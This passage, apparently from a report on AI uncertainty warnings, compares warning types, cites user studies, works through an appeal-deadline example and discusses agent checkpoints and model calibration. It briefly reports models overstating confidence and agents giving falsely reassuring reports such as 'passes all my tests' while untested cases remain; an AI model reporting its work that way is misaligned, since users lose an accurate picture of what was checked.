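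| Question or check before answering | A missing detail, or a test that the assistant can run | Supply the detail, or look at the test result | The exchange can make users trust the answer too much |
| Referral to a tool or person | Evidence that the model is likely to fail and the alternative is not | Get the answer from a better source | The alternative may be slow, expensive or equally ignorant |

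A domain notice warns the user whenever a request falls in a rare domain. It is the easiest warning to provide because the assistant only has to recognise the subject. It would make sense where a model fails most requests, as bare models do in Brainfuck, but if the model fails one request in ten, nine out of ten notices would accompany a correct answer.

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) tested uncertainty marks on single words, on parts of the reasoning and on the whole answer. Marking a smaller part leaves the user less to check, but it requires a better confidence signal, because a mark on the wrong part would draw her attention away from the error. In a file written in a rare format, the assistant should mark the field it may have misunderstood, since a low overall score wouldn't show the user where to look.

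Asking the user a question before answering can backfire. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 180 people used an assistant for everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock or finding a flat. For half of them, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences. Each person received three answers, two of which broke a stated requirement, such as being able to have the lock installed within a week.

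People who had answered questions were more satisfied and felt that the assistant understood them better. But they spent less time reviewing its answers and accepted more of them unchanged, including faulty ones. They were particularly likely to accept an error in a part of the decision that a question had covered. Of the 180 people in the whole sample, 143 had said they always or often compare options and check details when they work with AI.

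These questions asked about preferences, and the assistant followed the preferences people gave. A question that makes the user examine the answer may work differently. Zheng and colleagues cite a study in which questions designed to prompt reasoning helped people spot flawed claims. After writing a billing record, an assistant could ask the user which day the due date should fall on and compare the reply with its own result. If it asked only what colour the invoice should be, the user might feel understood even though neither of them had checked the date.

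Referral deals with the problem in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment, where people recognised doubtful answers but couldn't improve on them. Other kinds of warning also seem to work better when they explain how to respond to the danger. Zhou and colleagues cite an analysis of 127 papers which found this effect in messages that use fear to change behaviour.

### One request, two warnings

Suppose a user asks for the appeal deadline in the small county court described earlier, which allows 21 days but has its rules only on paper. The assistant's search again finds only other courts, three of which allow 30 days. A vague warning might read:

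> The deadline is 30 days. AI can make mistakes, so please check important information.

The user has no reason to doubt this answer more than any other. If she does want to check it, she may search the web and find the same three courts. A specific warning could read:

> I couldn't find this court's rules, so I can't give you a reliable deadline. Other courts' deadlines may not apply. I suggest asking the clerk's office today how many days you have, because the period may already be running.

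This version identifies the missing document, names someone who has it and explains why the user shouldn't wait. It also leaves out the 30-day figure, which she might remember and rely on. "I'm 60% sure it's 30 days" would be more informative than the vague warning, but it still wouldn't tell her what to check or whom to ask.

The assistant doesn't need a precise probability for this, because the possible loss is much larger than the trouble of a phone call. But it must notice that none of the passages is about the right court. In the experiments described earlier, a language model that read the search results caught 61% to 71% of unanswerable questions. If that rate held here, about a third of users in this position would get no specific warning and might read only that the deadline is 30 days.

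The assistant could also be wrong that the clerk can help. If the office is closed or gives legal information only in writing, the referral leaves the user with no answer. A good referral includes a second option, such as a local lawyer or the court's published contact address, if the assistant has found one.

### Warnings that users ignore

The earlier calculation of when to warn assumed that every user checks after a warning. If only some do, and the others lose no time by ignoring it, the threshold stays the same but warnings save less time. In the example with 10,000 requests, warning on either rarity or scattered answers produced 1,356 warnings and would save about 125 hours if every user checked. If users checked after only 30% of the warnings, it would save about 38 hours.

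About four in five of those warnings were false alarms, which could teach users to ignore them. Warning only on rare requests with scattered answers would produce 68 warnings, 82% of them correct. If users acted on all 68, that would save about 41 hours, slightly more than was saved by the much larger set of warnings, which users mostly ignored. An assistant could also interrupt the user for the 68 riskiest requests and put a small note beside the other flagged requests.

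The better policy depends on how often people check answers, and their own reports of this may be unreliable. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people said they had used their own reading of the linked sources for 64% to 72% of answers, depending on the group, but they had clicked a link for only 31% to 35%. Some may have counted reading the links' titles. A developer who wants to know whether warnings work should therefore record what users open and which errors they correct.

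### Warnings from agents

An agent can do a lot of damage before its user reads a warning. Suppose an employee asks an agent to change the due dates on 400 invoices in her company's billing format and send them to customers. If the agent counts days from the wrong end of the month, a warning in its final report comes after the customers have received the wrong dates. It would be better for the agent to change one invoice, show her the old and new due dates in ordinary calendar form, and wait for her approval before sending any.

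An agent can't ask its user about every doubt. If a job has 60 steps and the agent raises a false alarm on 5% of them, it will interrupt the user three times on average, and 95% of jobs will have at least one interruption. If it asks only before the two steps that it can't undo, about 10% of jobs will have a false alarm. The agent can still record its doubts about steps the user can reverse in a file for her to read later.

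A user's approval doesn't guarantee that she has looked carefully. Participants in Zheng and colleagues' study checked less after a short exchange with the assistant, and the same could happen when an agent asks for permission. If the agent shows her the actual change, she has something to check and is less likely to just click "yes" than if it only asks to continue.

An agent also has evidence that a bare model lacks, since it may have run its program, failed several times or written its own tests. Sharma and colleagues noted that agents' own tests often missed unusual inputs, so "The program passes all my tests" could give false reassurance about a program in an obscure language. A more useful report would be "This adds positive numbers correctly in three tests. I haven't tested negative numbers." If another agent summarises the work, it has to keep the sentence about negative numbers,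 or the user will see only the success.

### What laboratories ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents that describe how their models should behave. The first version of OpenAI's Model Spec, from May 2024, ranks five outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Under Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, Claude models should acknowledge uncertainty or a lack of knowledge when it is relevant, and avoid expressing more or less confidence than they have.

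Kim and colleagues' results support OpenAI's ranking. People in the first-person group were most accurate after an unhedged right answer, followed by a hedged right one, a hedged wrong one and an unhedged wrong one. The accuracy of people who saw no AI answer fell between the two hedged cases. But this ranking isn't enough to decide when a model should hedge, because that would require knowing in advance which of its answers are right.

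Calibration tests give some idea of how well models meet these standards. Moore (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that commercially available models were overconfident on average. They were more overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest ones, which departs from Anthropic's standard in both directions. The AA-Omniscience benchmark, described earlier, comes closer to testing OpenAI's ranking, but it includes an instruction to answer only when confident, which ordinary users rarely give.

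Neither test measures whether a model warns people in ordinary conversation, or whether its warnings are specific enough to act on. Moore's results are a particular concern for rare domains because models overstate their confidence most on hard tasks, and a task in a rare domain can be hard for the model even though people who know the domain find it easy.
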